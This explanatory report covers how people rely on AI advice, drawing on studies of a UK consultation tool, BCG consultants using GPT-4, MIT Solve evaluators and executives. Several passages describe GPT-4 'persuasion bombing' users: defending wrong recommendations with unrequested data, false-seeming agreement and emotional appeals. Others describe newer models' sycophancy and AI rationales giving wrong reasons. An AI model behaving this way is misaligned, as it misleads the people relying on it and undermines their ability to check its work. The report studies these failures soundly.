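If Consult and the reviewers each assigned 100 labels, a score of 0.76 would mean that 76 matched. Consult would have added 24 labels that the reviewers rejected and missed 24 that they wanted. Even so, Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes in almost the same order of popularity. This is possible because wrongly added and missed labels can cancel out in the totals. A minister could probably rely on the ranking to learn the most common complaints, but an official using the labels to find everyone who raised a particular complaint would miss some people.

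The comparison may also overstate how often people would agree with Consult independently. The reviewers seem to have started from its labels and changed the ones they thought wrong, so those labels could have influenced their choices. The median review took 23 seconds per response, according to Digital Government Hub. At 200 words a minute, a reviewer could read about 77 words in that time, with no time left to consider which other themes might apply. A stronger test would have two people code the same responses without seeing the AI's labels. Their agreement with each other would show whether 0.76 is low for this task or about as high as people achieve.

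The UK government announced after the test that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. This saves substantial time, but reading every response would still be possible. At 23 seconds each, 100,000 responses would take about 640 hours, or two 40-hour weeks for a team of eight. Long responses or many questions would increase that time.

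### Popular themes and important responses

A high F1 score would show that Consult can apply a list of themes much as people do, but not that the list is complete. Digital Government Hub lists detecting missing themes as an area for improvement, along with the sign-off process and reviewers' trust in the tool. Suppose five of the 2,207 respondents pointed out that a definition in the proposals would accidentally ban a routine skin treatment. If no theme covered the point, leaving it out would barely change the ranking, even though it could be the most useful comment the government received.

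Officials can search the dashboard for such points, but they need some idea of what to look for. They could also read every response that fits none of the themes, and a random sample of the rest. The sample would be a good way to estimate how often the AI mislabels responses, but it could easily miss a rare objection. If five of the 2,207 responses made the point about skin treatments, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them only about 38% of the time.

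Even if AI sorts the responses perfectly, officials making policy still have to decide how much weight each group's concerns deserve. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so a theme's popularity doesn't show what the public thinks. Clinic owners worried about fees may write in large numbers, while customers with infections may not know that the consultation exists. Human coders don't weigh these concerns when they label responses, so an AI's agreement with them is little evidence of the policy's quality.

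### AI advice and policy models

There is very little evidence on whether officials make better policy with AI advice. The Consult evaluation measured sorting, and the documents from HUD and the Transportation Department describe tools and procedures. None compares officials' decisions with and without AI advice.

Governments also want AI to predict what their policies will do. According to HUD's slides, the software would soon estimate complex economic effects. The Transportation Department's strategy proposes a "digital twin", a computer model of the national transport system, updated with live data, that planners could use to test a new port or rail line before paying for it. These are plans, and neither document reports a test of whether officials notice when such a model is wrong.

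A useful policy model has to predict what will happen when a government changes something, which past correlations may not reveal. For example, towns with speed cameras might have fewer road deaths because of the cameras, or because those towns also have better hospitals. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether language models point out this kind of problem. The experiment, which had no human participants, gave six scenarios about companies adopting AI to OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In each scenario, the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause.

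The models withheld a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of answers when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice about the same data. Their caution also varied greatly with the wording of the practical request. Only one of the 200 answers to requests for a recommendation or a rationale withheld a causal conclusion, compared with at least 22 of the other 40 practical answers, a minimum inferred from the reported rates. An official who asks an AI to draft the case for a policy is therefore making the kind of request least likely to produce a warning.

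A follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. The request takes little effort, and an official could make it before reading a draft closely. But every scenario had weak evidence, so the experiment did not test whether the request would also make the models' answers more cautious when the evidence was strong. If it did, an official who always asked might reject good policies along with bad ones.

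## Strategy consultants working with GPT-4

Okumura's experiment shows what advice a manager might get from AI, but not what the manager would do with it. A randomised experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a leading strategy consulting firm, tested this on trained professionals in May and June 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that 758 consultants took part, about 7% of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. BCG collected the data, and three of the nine researchers came from the firm.

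Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard, because their results could affect their bonuses and BCG told the supervisors of the top 20% how well those consultants had done.

About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered up to 18 questions, which asked for things such as ideas, market segments, slogans and a memo to the boss. Graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4 and 5.9 to those who also had the prompt training. Consultants with GPT-4 also answered more of the questions and reached the last one about 20 minutes sooner. The weaker half gained more, but the stronger half also improved.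 Using GPT-4's suggestions was sensible on this task.

### A case built to mislead GPT-4

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. He wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words that recommended a brand and suggested ways to improve it.

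The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its figures meant. The researchers adapted the case from the kind BCG uses in job interviews and tested it several times. They wanted good consultants to solve it but GPT-4 to get it wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions, figures and interviews.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
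| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Recommended the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the memo, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two groups with GPT-4, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without it. These consultants had everything a validator is supposed to need, including the source documents and plenty of unused time, and they alone decided what the memo recommended. They were also competent to solve the case, since five out of six colleagues did so without GPT-4. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in ability, so the natural explanation is over-reliance on GPT-4.

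The consultants' own judgment still helped. If GPT-4's unguided answer was nearly always wrong, as the researchers intended, most of the 65% who recommended the right brand must have overruled it, steered it to a better answer or solved the case themselves. Consultants with GPT-4 therefore probably did much better than GPT-4 alone, but worse than consultants without it.

A senior colleague reading the memos would have had trouble spotting the wrong ones. The graders who scored coherence did not know which brand was correct, and they rated memos written with GPT-4 more highly whether or not the recommendation was right. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for correct memos written without it. The score of 7 is approximate because it relies on a comparison with only about 20 wrong memos written without AI. Still, the direction of the difference is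 worrying for any firm where partners judge a recommendation by how well it reads. Written rationales can also sway people who review business proposals.

### Why prompt training may have made things worse

Consultants who had GPT-4 and prompt training were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those who had only GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the training reduced accuracy, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the training made no difference.

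The gap has a plausible explanation, though. The training covered how to use GPT-4 effectively, and it slightly improved results on the shoe task. Consultants who know how to get a polished answer may be more inclined to use it, so their results would depend more on whether the answer is good. The trained group also spent about five minutes less on the Kleding case than the group with GPT-4 alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The trial doesn't show whether they saved that time by skipping the interviews or just by typing less.

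Firms often treat prompt training as a safeguard, but the Kleding result is a reason to keep it separate from training in checking. A course could include a few cases the AI gets wrong, so that staff see what a convincing wrong answer looks like. This experiment did not test that kind of training.

### What has aged and what hasn't

The 19-point fall is not an estimate of the harm AI does to business advice today, or of the harm it did in 2023. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed it. The researchers also tested only one case, which they deliberately chose because GPT-4 got it wrong. If 5% of a firm's recommendations had contained a trap like Kleding's, giving its staff GPT-4 would have added about one wrong recommendation in every hundred. The firm would have had to weigh that error, which might have cost a client millions,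 against better and faster work on many of the other recommendations.

The consultants' behaviour is more likely to hold for newer models. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe AI's abilities as a "jagged technological frontier" because AI can do one task well and another badly even when the two seem equally hard to a person. The shoe and clothing brand tasks both looked like ordinary consulting work. A consultant who had just seen GPT-4 write an excellent marketing plan had no obvious reason to expect it to misread a spreadsheet.

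Each new model changes which tasks AI does well, so experience with the old one becomes a poorer guide. New models probably also fail less often, so people get less practice at noticing failures. But employees in 2026 have used AI far more than the consultants had in mid-2023, and some will have learned to be suspicious of it. The consultants were also early in their careers, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that experienced managers might respond differently.

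### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

The two groups that had GPT-4 for the Kleding case included 244 consultants in total. BCG's platform recorded their prompts and GPT-4's replies, so researchers could study how each consultant had worked as well as the final memos. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly 5,000 of these interactions. The researchers also interviewed the consultants afterwards.

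They sorted people by two questions: who chose what needed to be done, and who worked out how to do it.

| Style | Share of consultants | Control over what to do | Control over how to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Consultant | Largely GPT-4 |
| Centaur | 14% | Consultant | Consultant |
| Self-automator | 27% | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Nobody used the fourth possible style, in which the AI sets the tasks and the person decides how to carry them out.

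Consultants classed as "cyborgs" used GPT-4 at every stage. They broke the case into steps, gave it a role to play, added data, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its own work. The researchers call this "fused co-creation" because the consultant's contribution is hard to separate from the AI's.

Centaurs, named after the mythical creatures that are half human and half horse, kept a clear division of labour. They used GPT-4 for background on an industry, for methods and for polishing text they had written themselves. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* gives the example of a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. The standard formula for average annual growth over those four years is

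growth = (size in 2017 ÷ size in 2013)^(1/4) − 1

Centaurs had less to verify, like the judges who used JudgeGPT only to edit their own text. A formula is also much quicker to check than a choice of brand.

Self-automators typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts. In this group, 44% accepted GPT-4's output unchanged, which is roughly 29 people, or one in eight of all the consultants who had GPT-4. The rest made only superficial edits. The share who changed nothing could be higher in ordinary offices. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *3 ways to use AI* that the participants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching.

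Handing over a whole task can be efficient for routine work that the AI is good at, and a consultant who had handed over the shoe questions might have done well. The self-automators' mistake was to hand over an investment decision without finding out whether GPT-4 could be trusted with it.

An employer who looks only at the finished work could easily misclassify people. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who argues with the AI for half an hour before accepting a revised draft can look the same in the data as a self-automator who accepts the first draft.

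### How the three styles compared

Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often. Cyborgs were less accurate, but their memos were about as persuasive as the centaurs'. Self-automators wrote the least persuasive memos.

The researchers also found that the groups differed in what they learned. Centaurs strengthened their knowledge of business analysis ("upskilling") by asking targeted questions. Cyborgs became better at working with AI ("newskilling"). Self-automators gained neither kind of skill. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs maintained their business expertise, while Walsh reports that they gained little of it. Both can be true, since people can keep a skill without improving it.

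These findings about skill are the least certain part of the study. The consultants spent about half an hour on the case, and the evidence seems to come mainly from their conversations with GPT-4 and from the interviews. Looking up a growth formula once doesn't show that a consultant will remember it a month later. The Minnesota trials had the same limitation. To measure skill directly, the researchers would have had to give everyone another case to do without AI some weeks later.

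The comparison of accuracy has a different problem, which is that the researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4 but the consultants chose how to use it. Those who became centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with, who needed less help and would have solved the case whichever style they used. Suppose that strong analysts get the case right 85% of the time and weaker ones 55%, however they work. If 70% of centaurs but only 40% of cyborgs are strong analysts, centaurs will be right 76% of the time and cyborgs 67%, even though style has no effect.

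Spotting a mistake could also have led to the style, rather than the other way round. A consultant who noticed a mistake in GPT-4's first answer might have gone back to the spreadsheet and so looked like a centaur, while one who noticed nothing kept chatting. Researchers could help address the first problem by comparing centaurs and cyborgs who had done equally well on the baseline task, which everybody did without AI, but that wouldn't help with the second.

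Even if centaurs owed their accuracy to their style, the advantage may be specific to this case. They did most of the analysis themselves, so they worked most like the consultants who had no AI, and those consultants did best. On a task that GPT-4 did better than people, the same caution could have made centaurs less accurate than self-automators. The researchers recommend the centaur style for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. That is reasonable when nobody knows how reliable the AI is, but a different style could be best for a task on which a firm has thoroughly tested the AI.

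The groups are also uneven in size, and the boundaries between them are unclear. There were only about 34 Centaurs, so moving a few people between groups could noticeably change their accuracy. On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026) calls the styles useful archetypes, not rigid categories, and notes that the sample is narrow. A better test would randomly assign some consultants to do the analysis themselves and use AI only for specific questions, and others to work with it throughout. Both groups would get some cases that the AI gets right and some that it gets wrong.

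### How many consultants challenged GPT-4

When some consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it usually replied with more arguments for its original answer. Steven Randazzo and five colleagues, most of whom also worked on the analysis of the three styles, call this "persuasion bombing". Walsh describes their study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

Published accounts give different sample sizes. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, while Ferrazzi and Smith report 72 in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* mentions 132 attempts at validation among 244 people. These figures could all be correct if they count different things.

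| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| 244 | Consultants who had GPT-4 for the Kleding case |
| 72 | Those who tried to validate its output in the conversation |
| 132 | Their attempts to do so |
| 4,339 | All the prompts that the 244 consultants wrote |

Walsh attributes the 4,339 prompts to the 72 consultants, which would be about 60 each. Consultants with GPT-4 spent an average of 28 minutes on the case, so they would have had to write a prompt roughly every 28 seconds and read the replies in between. Spread over all 244 consultants, the total is about 18 each, which is much more believable.

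On this reading, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the conversation. Some of them may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet without typing anything, which would not appear in the log. The cyborgs' style supposedly included validating answers and pushing back. But there were about 146 cyborgs, so even if all 72 challengers were cyborgs, about half of the group never tried to validate an answer in the conversation.

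### One exchange, step by step

According to Walsh, GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. The exchange below, including its figures, is invented, but it follows those stages and uses a phrase Walsh quotes from a real reply.

Suppose the spreadsheet shows that the women's brand grew its revenue by 30%, from €40 million to €52 million, while the men's brand grew by 10%, from €50 million to €55 million. GPT-4 recommends the women's brand. But in the interview notes, a sales manager mentions that €10 million of the women's revenue came from a single order of airline uniforms that won't be repeated. Without that order, the women's brand grew by only 5%, to €42 million, and the men's brand is the better choice.

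The consultant asks whether the recommendation accounts for the uniforms. GPT-4 returns a table comparing growth, profit margins and market forecasts for all three brands, and concludes that the women's brand is still the strongest. Every figure for the women's brand still includes the uniforms, although the table looks like a new analysis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested data like this can overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

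The consultant points out that the order was a one-off. GPT-4's next reply begins with an apology and the words "You are correct in your assessment", followed by a promise to be more transparent. It describes the uniforms as a minor adjustment and keeps the same recommendation. A hurried reader could easily mistake the apology and agreement for a correction.

When the consultant objects again, GPT-4 combines several kinds of appeal. It sets out a calculation line by line, which makes the reply look careful, and projects that the women's brand will earn €67.6 million next year. This figure sounds precise, but it is just the €52 million the consultant has already questioned plus another 30%. GPT-4 also writes about what "we" can achieve together.

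The researchers classify such appeals using the classical terms ethos (credibility), logos (logic) and pathos (emotion). A consultant would do better to ask whether a reply contains any evidence about the disputed point, and none of these three does. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the conversation. Here, subtracting €10 million from €52 million in the spreadsheet would have settled the matter after the first reply.

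How much a consultant should learn from GPT-4 standing by its answer depends on how often it does so when it is right and when it is wrong:

odds it is right, after the reply = odds before × (chance of this reply if right ÷ chance of this reply if wrong)

Suppose the consultant thinks there is a 40% chance that GPT-4 has chosen the correct brand. If GPT-4 stands by right answers 95% of the time and wrong ones 90% of the time, the fact that it stood by this answer raises the chance only to about 41%. If it stood by wrong answers only 30% of the time, the chance would rise to about 68%. A consultant who finds the reply reassuring is assuming something like the second case, but the study suggests that GPT-4 was closer to the first. A reply can still deserve more weight if it points to a fact that the consultant had missed and can look up.

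### Whether the arguments changed anyone's mind

The conversations are good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but much weaker evidence that its replies changed the consultants' decisions. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4's confident justification of a wrong answer convinced some cyborgs who had tried to validate it. Randazzo told Walsh that a person may be persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Persuasion therefore probably worked sometimes, but these statements don't show how often, or what those consultants would have done if GPT-4 had replied differently.

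The results of the main experiment can't fill the gap. Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 85 recommended the wrong brand. At the error rate of the group without AI, about 38 would have done so, which leaves about 47 extra wrong recommendations. Some of these may have come from consultants who challenged GPT-4 and gave in, but others surely came from self-automators who never challenged it. GPT-4's first answer may also have anchored consultants so firmly that they would have kept it even if it had replied neutrally.

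Comparing the 72 challengers' accuracy with everyone else's wouldn't settle the question, because people challenge answers for different reasons. Those who have noticed a mistake would probably do better than average whatever GPT-4 replied, and those who are confused by the subject would probably do worse.

An experiment could separate these effects by varying how GPT-4 responds to a consultant's first challenge. Each consultant would randomly receive the usual defence, a one-line restatement of the answer, or a neutral list of the evidence on each side. Consultants would record their choice of brand and their confidence in it before and after seeing the response. The experiment would also need cases in which GPT-4's first answer was right, to measure how often consultants wrongly reject it.

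Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, doubts that the business case has a correct answer and suggests that a student might reasonably defend the same position against a professor. In the main experiment, however, 84.5% of the consultants without AI independently chose the brand that the case's designers considered correct. That would be odd if the choice were a matter of taste, although people who work for the same firm may also share its assumptions.

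He argues more convincingly that a language model asked to validate its answer will defend it, because it imitates how people respond to the same request. Some of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, and it did. A consultant who wants the AI to reconsider could instead ask it for the best case for another brand, or start a new conversation that doesn't contain the original answer. Lifshitz sees a commercial cause, telling Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". That may be right, but conversation logs aren't evidence of why OpenAI trained the model as it did.

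### Whether newer models behave the same way

Randazzo's study covers one model from 2023, and later models may have the opposite fault. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models change their position when someone argues with them over several turns. It used questions about knowledge and safety, and tried both arguments meant to correct the model and arguments meant to mislead it. It reports a worrying trend in newer models towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

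The two findings are compatible. GPT-4 also flattered the consultants and told them they were correct, but it kept its recommendation, whereas a more sycophantic model would drop that too. The tests were also very different, since defending an investment memo leaves much more room for argument than answering a knowledge question. Neither study covers the models that consultants use at the end of 2026.

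A model that gives way too easily is no better for a validator than one that never does. If a consultant wrongly believed the uniform order belonged to the men's brand and challenged a correct recommendation, a sycophantic model would apologise and switch to the wrong brand. The consultant would think the check had worked, and the record would look as if a diligent human had corrected an AI's mistake.

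Before relying on challenges as a form of review, a firm could test whether the model changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. Staff could take 200 past cases with known answers, 100 that the model gets right and 100 that it gets wrong, and object to every answer in the same words. If the model changed 80 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, an objection would be a useful test. If it changed 75 of the right ones instead of 10, a consultant could infer almost nothing from a change of answer.

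## Executives, proposal reviewers and business owners given AI advice

Unlike the BCG consultants' case, whose designers knew the right answer, many business decisions have no answer that anyone can check. A fund that rejects a start-up may never find out what the start-up would have achieved with funding, and a shopkeeper who cuts prices on an AI's advice can't see what sales would have been at the old prices. Three experiments tested AI advice on judgments like these with evaluators of start-up proposals, executives forecasting a share price, and small-business owners in Kenya.

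### Bare recommendations and written rationales

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for start-ups that tackle social problems and screens hundreds of applications a year. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals with no AI, with only a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The team released its first working paper in August 2024, so newer models have long since surpassed the one that gave the advice.

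Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation were "19% more likely" to agree with it. The figure evidently means percentage points. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology consultancy's summary of the study, reports that evaluators who saw no recommendation made the same decision as the AI in 54% of cases, while those who saw one agreed in roughly 75%. A relative increase of 19% would have raised agreement only to about 64%. As with the bail recommendations in Dane County, most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

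Overall, evaluators followed the AI roughly 75% of the time with or without a rationale, but a rationale made them more likely to follow it when it recommended rejection. In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues reported that both kinds of AI advice led to better decisions than no advice, and warned that rationales might make people reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

The 2026 version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports the firmer finding that AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Rationales also led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

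Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the AI recommended rejecting proposals that experts rated highly, evaluators overruled it 80% of the time if it gave no rationale, but only 40% of the time if it gave one.

Overall agreement could barely change despite such a large fall if the AI wrongly rejected only a few good proposals. If it wrongly rejected three of the 48, a 40-point fall in overrides would raise overall agreement by just 2.5 points. An organisation that tracked only its approval rate would probably miss the fall. With only three such proposals, the 80% and 40% would also depend on how people reacted to three particular rationales, and another three might have given quite different results. Ayoubi also didn't say how often evaluators without AI kept those proposals, so it is unclear whether a recommendation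 without a rationale had any effect.

Okoone reports that rationales reduced the opposite mistake, passing a proposal that the experts would have rejected. Suppose the AI rejects 100 proposals, of which 20 are good and 80 are weak. The table uses Ayoubi's override rates for the good proposals. The override rates for the weak ones, 40% without a rationale and 35% with one, are assumptions.

| Result of reviewing 100 AI rejections | Bare recommendation | With a rationale |
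|---|---|---|
| Good proposals rescued | 16 | 8 |
| Good proposals lost | 4 | 12 |
| Weak proposals passed | 32 | 28 |
| Total errors | 36 | 40 |

The total hardly changes, but three times as many good proposals are rejected. Rejecting a good proposal is the worse mistake in a first screening because nobody looks at it again, while later judges still review any weak proposal that gets through. A bank screening payments for fraud might prefer the second column, since a wrongly blocked payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one.

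### Why a fluent reason lowers scrutiny

An AI might advise an evaluator to reject a proposal for a solar-powered vaccine fridge. An evaluator who sees only the word "reject" may wonder why, open the application and find that 12 rural clinics have already used the fridge for a year. Another evaluator is told that the team has not shown that rural clinics could maintain the equipment. Because this reason sounds like the opinion of someone who has read the application, the second evaluator has less cause to open it and find the trial. Wright quotes the 2026 paper's description of this as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

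Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and its assessments on different criteria were consistent. Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy when one model wrote every assessment than when several people judged the proposal separately, because a single misreading of the application can affect all of the model's assessments.

Checking a rationale can also take as much work as doing the task without it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and participants tended to accept the AI's answer. An evaluator faces the same choice with the fridge team, because finding out whether it really ignored maintenance means reading the application.

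These explanations would apply to recommendations to pass a proposal as well as to recommendations to reject one. Okoone attributes the difference between the two to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal also commits no money and is easy to defend, especially when the AI has already given reasons for it. The bail judges who followed recommendations more closely before elections may have valued them for a similar reason.

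Other experiments give partial support. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment on classification tasks, varied how persuasive the AI's explanations were. People decided about as accurately with any of the explanations as with the AI's prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, more persuasive explanations seemed to make people worse at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. DHInsights (2026) reports a possibly similar problem in a study of doctors and laypeople judging skin lesions, where explanations did harm in some situations.

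Explanations can have the opposite effect when they reveal something the reader objects to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to overrule it, even though following its recommendation would have made the most profit. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan also found that participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

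The lending explanations showed participants which facts had changed the prediction. By contrast, as Ayoubi pointed out, a language model's rationale for rejecting a start-up is a justification the model has written, and it may not describe how the model reached its verdict. A reader can therefore find the rationale convincing and still know little about whether the verdict is reliable.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

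MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its real competition. The tool estimated each application's chance of passing and sorted applications into "pass", "fail" and "to review". Staff made decisions only on applications marked "to review". They rejected most of these, with rejection rates ranging from 59% for economic prosperity to 73% for health.

Staff then audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed without them, and agreed with 70 of its decisions. Of the other ten, the tool had passed eight that staff would have failed, and failed two that staff passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one of those two and wrong about the other, although that application wasn't good enough to reach the semi-finals (MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*).

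This is encouraging, but MIT Solve didn't say how many of the 80 were rejections. Two disputed rejections out of 40 would be a much better record than two out of 10. The tool's wrong rejections also matter more here than in the experiment, because there was no evaluator to overrule them.

The audit found much more to correct in the tool's reasons. In 53% of cases where staff and the tool both rejected an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. If both figures cover the same rejections, at least 16% of those rejections had both a reason that staff thought was wrong and a rationale they judged good enough to send.

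Reading the tool's reason for a verdict is therefore an unreliable way to check the verdict. The tool can correctly reject an application but give a bad reason, and a reviewer who spots the flaw may wrongly overrule the rejection. MIT Solve decided it wasn't ready to send the tool's rationales to applicants.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

Unlike a proposal evaluator, who can check what the AI has written against the application, a forecaster can't look up next month's share price. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, using a version from mid-2025 or earlier, while the other half talked to each other. Everyone then made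 a second forecast.

| | After using ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Forecasts rose | Forecasts became more conservative |
| Confidence | Overconfidence increased | Less overconfident than ChatGPT users |
| Accuracy | Worse than before | Better than before |

The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers contributed to the overconfidence (Parra-Moyano). The choice of Nvidia may have contributed too. The researchers chose it because its share price had risen so much (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*), and much of the writing about the company was presumably enthusiastic.

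The finding about optimism is stronger than the finding about accuracy. Every participant adds information about whether ChatGPT raises forecasts, but all forecasts made for the same share on the same day are judged against a single later price. Suppose the price is $150, the ChatGPT users predict $165 on average and the others predict $155. If the price a month later is $145, the ChatGPT users' average is $20 too high and the others' is $10 too high. If it is $170, the averages are $5 and $15 too low, and the ChatGPT users look more accurate with the same forecasts. Repeating the exercise with 50 companies, including some whose shares had been falling, would show whether ChatGPT makes executives less accurate or only more optimistic.

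Overconfidence is hard to establish for the same reason. Someone who is 90% sure of each forecast should be right about nine times in ten, so testing their confidence takes more than one forecast. Even if 150 people were all confident of the same rise and it didn't happen, they might have been unlucky rather than overconfident.

The comparison also combines two effects, since no group revised its forecasts without either ChatGPT or discussion. ChatGPT may have misled one half while discussion helped the other. Discussion can help even when nobody knows much about chips, because people's mistakes partly cancel out. If four executives make independent errors with a typical size of $20, the typical error of their average is $10. Four executives who each consult ChatGPT may lose some of this benefit, because its answers to them are likely to be similar.

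If everyone on a company committee prepared for a meeting with the same AI, the members might take their agreement as a sign that they were right, when it came from a shared source. Four similar opinions would then deserve little more weight than one. The members could still gain from the AI's advice if it was more accurate than their own first guesses.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Unlike these two experiments, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) followed what happened to businesses after somebody acted on the AI's advice. In a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, the researchers randomly chose who received an AI business assistant and measured revenue and profit. The assistant used GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

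The assistant had no detectable effect on average, but stronger businesses did just over 15% better with it and weaker ones about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%.

A gain of that size would be easy to miss. With 320 businesses in each group and a standard deviation as large as the average result, for example, the margin of error on the average effect would be about 15 percentage points either way, although adjusting for each business's earlier results would reduce it. The trial therefore doesn't show that the true average effect was zero. For an organisation that wants to offer such an assistant to struggling shopkeepers, the estimated loss among weaker businesses matters more than the average.

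This pattern is the reverse of the one at BCG, where weaker consultants gained more from GPT-4 when they developed a new shoe. Graders scored the consultants on text that GPT-4 could help write. The Kenyan owners had to decide which suggestions suited their business and then carry them out, so a well-written answer helped only if they used it well.

### Whether the choice of advice explains the gap

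Otis and colleagues looked for differences between the stronger and weaker owners at each step, from asking a question to acting on the answer. They concluded that the gap came from how the owners selected from the advice and put it into practice, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received.

If that is right, the stronger owners were better at checking the AI's advice. An assistant might suggest a discount, longer opening hours, a new product line and a loyalty card in one answer. An owner who knows the customers can ignore three of these and try the fourth, while a less capable owner may try whichever sounds most impressive.

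The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the assistant affected the two groups differently. The owners chose which advice to follow, just as the BCG consultants chose their working styles. Ruling out differences in questions and answers means that the cause came afterwards, but it could be something other than judgment. Owners might have selected advice badly or lacked the money to implement it properly, and only the first is a failure of checking.

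The same advice can also help one business and hurt another. Suppose two shops sell an item for 100 shillings, and their owners ask the same question and follow the same advice to cut the price by 10%. The first shop pays 70 shillings for the item, so its margin falls from 30 to 20 and it needs to sell 50% more to earn the same profit. The second pays 85, so its margin falls from 15 to 5 and it needs to sell three times as many. If sales rise by 60% at both shops, the first earns more and the second loses nearly half its profit on the item.

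The second owner arguably should have done this calculation and rejected the advice, but the first owner may not have done it either. The first shop's profits would rise because its costs were lower, and a researcher who saw only the accounts might attribute the rise to the owner's judgment.

A further trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving the assistant's suggestions to three groups of weaker owners. One group would receive the suggestions as usual, one would also have an experienced local trader mark those worth trying, and one would also receive a small grant to carry out whichever they chose. If poor selection causes the losses, the trader's marks should reduce them. If the grant helps and the marks don't, the owners' main problem is money. Bad results in all three groups would suggest that the advice doesn't suit struggling businesses.

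### What each experiment counts as a good decision

The three experiments differ greatly in whether anyone can tell when the AI was wrong, and so in whether they can measure over-reliance.

| Experiment | Standard for a good decision | Can it identify wrong AI advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up proposals | The verdict of four experts | Yes, if the experts are right |
| Nvidia forecasts | The share price a month later | Only afterwards, and a sensible forecast can still miss |
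| Kenyan businesses | Revenue and profit | Not for individual suggestions |

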